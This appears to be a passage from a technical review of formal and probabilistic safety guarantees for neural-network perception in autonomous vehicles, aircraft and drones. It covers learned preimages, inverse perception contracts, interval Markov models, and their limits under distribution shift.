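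In the experiment, the team recorded 5,000 pairs of observations and true states during three hours of safe driving in 20 kinds of weather. Instead of constructing M and reversing it, they used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network to go directly from the observation to the state. The network's weights are probability distributions, not fixed numbers, so repeated queries with the same observation give slightly different answers. Together, these answers serve as the preimage.

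With the correction, 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) became safe, and the nine in clear weather stayed safe. The car was only slightly slower in the 33 recovered scenarios, taking 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception and at most 5.2% longer. In one run that the team examined closely, the steering differed noticeably from that with perfect perception only where the road curved more sharply and the set of possible states widened.

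The team examined the logs of the other 12 scenarios and found that in each of them the true state had at some point been outside the preimage. This breaks the theorem's second assumption, so the guarantee no longer applied. But the 12 failures were unevenly distributed:

| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Unsafe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 9 |
| Stanley | 15 | 3 |
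| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 0 |

All three controllers used the same perception module and the same correction and differed only in how they steered, so poor conformance can't be the whole explanation. Some controllers probably tolerate a wrong state estimate better than others, and the problem with the third assumption may also have contributed.

### From 91.2% to 100%

On scenarios outside its training data, the network's preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the theorem requires 100%. If images were independent and arrived at ten a second, the probability that the preimage contained the true state for every image in one second of driving would be 0.912¹⁰, or about 40%.

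A ten-minute drive produces 6,000 images. For a 99% chance that all of them conform, the preimage could miss the true state only about once in 600,000 images. To demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence, the team would need about 1.8 million independent labelled images with no misses.

Real misses tend to come in runs, separated by longer stretches of good images. A single miss does little harm if the next image corrects it a tenth of a second later, which may be why so many scenarios were safe despite the 91.2%. Several misses in a row are more dangerous. The team could enlarge the preimages to include the true state more often, but the car would then act on more pessimistic states and drive more slowly. They acknowledge that any method that learns the preimage from data will have the same gap.

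Missed objects are as hard to cover with a preimage as with the fixed margin in the Simplex example. One of the paper's pictures shows YOLO failing to detect the vehicle ahead in bad weather. The preimage of "no vehicle" should therefore include states with a vehicle directly in front of the car, and a controller that acted on the riskiest of these states would brake whenever YOLO reported an empty road. To avoid this, engineers would need a guarantee that the detector never misses a vehicle within a certain distance. Perception Simplex has such a guarantee for its LiDAR algorithm, under stated conditions, but nobody has one for YOLO.

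The method is therefore best suited to measuring something known to be present, such as the runway ahead of an aircraft on final approach or the lane a car is in on a marked road. It is less suited to pedestrian detection, where the detector has to determine whether a pedestrian is there at all.

### Inverse perception contracts

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) had earlier trained a network that takes an estimate and outputs an ellipsoid of possible true values. Training penalises the network when the true value lies outside the ellipsoid. It also penalises the ellipsoid's volume, since otherwise the network could make the ellipsoid large enough to contain every possible value. Unlike a perception contract, an inverse contract has no correctness condition, so the designer has to decide how the controller should use the ellipsoid.

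The team tested the method on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad without knowing where the pad was. The quadcopter landed if the ellipsoid fitted inside a 10 by 10 by 5 centimetre box, and otherwise flew to the near side of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that trusted its first measurement failed in nine. The perception module was conventional software that recognises a printed marker, and most of its error arose because the camera and the position-tracking system were not synchronised. The trials therefore show the benefit of knowing when to measure again, but not how well the method copes with a neural network's errors.

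With the camera setting used in training, the true position was outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. (The paper mentions about 300 measurements per test, but a single error in 300 would already be 0.33%.) Increasing the camera's software buffer from one image to five, which made the images older, raised the rate almost sixtyfold, to 11.05%.

Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on the error rate. With high probability, it is at most the average training loss plus

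(12L/α)√(p/N) + ε,

where p is the number of weights in the network, N is the number of training examples, L measures how sensitive the result is to the weights, α is a training setting and ε is a small allowance. Their network has more than 8,000 weights and they had 5,000 examples, so the first term is more than 15L/α. Unless L is very small compared with α, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. It also assumes independent examples from an unchanging distribution, which is even stricter than the assumption behind conformal prediction.

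Learning the inverse directly has another drawback, which also affects the cruise-control network. A true preimage includes every state that could have produced the observation, however rare, but a network learns from how often each state occurs. Suppose that among 1,000 training examples with a reported gap of 45 metres, the true gap was about 45 metres in 999 and 35 metres in one. A set that leaves out the 35 metres is right 99.9% of the time and much smaller, so training will favour it, even though the omitted case is the dangerous one.

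### Checking the assumptions in a new environment

A contract built in one environment may not hold in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) assess whether it does. They replace the contract's fixed sets with probabilities, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft, and proceed in three stages.

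First, they divide the possible states into small tiles and use labelled data to estimate how often the perception module returns each estimate in each tile. They put a confidence interval around every frequency. This gives an interval Markov decision process, a model of how the system moves from tile to tile in which each probability is a range. The ranges contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − α.

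Next, a program called a model checker finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour that these ranges allow. This is 1 − β.

Finally, the team collects labelled data in the new environment and calculates the probability, 1 − γ, that the module's frequencies there also lie within the ranges. The combined guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. A smaller α widens the ranges, which makes a new environment more likely to fit within them but lowers the probability of safety that the model checker can guarantee.

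In the main test, a simulated agent had to reach a target without hitting a barrier. The model checker guaranteed a 69% chance of success from the farthest starting point and 84% from the nearest. The validity score, 1 − γ, was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four data sets from the original environment, and zero for all ten from environments with shifted estimates. This separation is less impressive because the shifts were large enough to reduce the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50% or less. The team left out smaller shifts, which an engineer would most need help with, because it could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the model.

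The guarantee was also loose. All 1,000 simulated runs in the original environment succeeded, but the safety bound for this comparison was 58%, and multiplying it by the highest validity score gives only 45%. Even 45% is optimistic, because the score is the median over all tiles and could be high even if perception were badly wrong in nearly half of them. The team's theorem applies to their most conservative method, which would use the worst tile's score, but they found that tiles with little data made that score unreliable.

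The method also needs labelled data from the new environment. A company could collect this data before sending its cars to another city, but a car can't collect it when fog comes down. Even this simple two-variable model had about 16,000 transitions, so Peper and colleagues name scalability as the method's most obvious limitation.

### Where the missing specification has gone

A perception contract is a machine-checkable specification of how accurate a neural network has to be in each state. It doesn't specify how images relate to the world. Engineers represent that relation through the labelled data and their choice of which environmental factors to vary.

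Astorga and colleagues state that nobody can prove conformance formally, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which state. They can only test it on data, which gives the overall share of estimates that conform. Hoeffding's formula concerns only this share, so the number of samples it requires doesn't depend on the number of environmental factors. About 34,500 samples would be enough for two factors or for twenty. However, 92% of estimates could conform to a contract overall while every estimate from images in some rare kind of light violates it.

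The list of factors is a matter of judgement. The cruise-control method assumes that experts will name the most important ones. Li and colleagues' landing results cover brightness and sun angle (the team analysed fog and rain separately), but not a dirty lens or fresh paint on the runway. The designers of the taxiing monitor added skid marks to their list only after the aircraft strayed. An engineer can still read a list of factors and look for omissions, which nobody can do with a network's weights.
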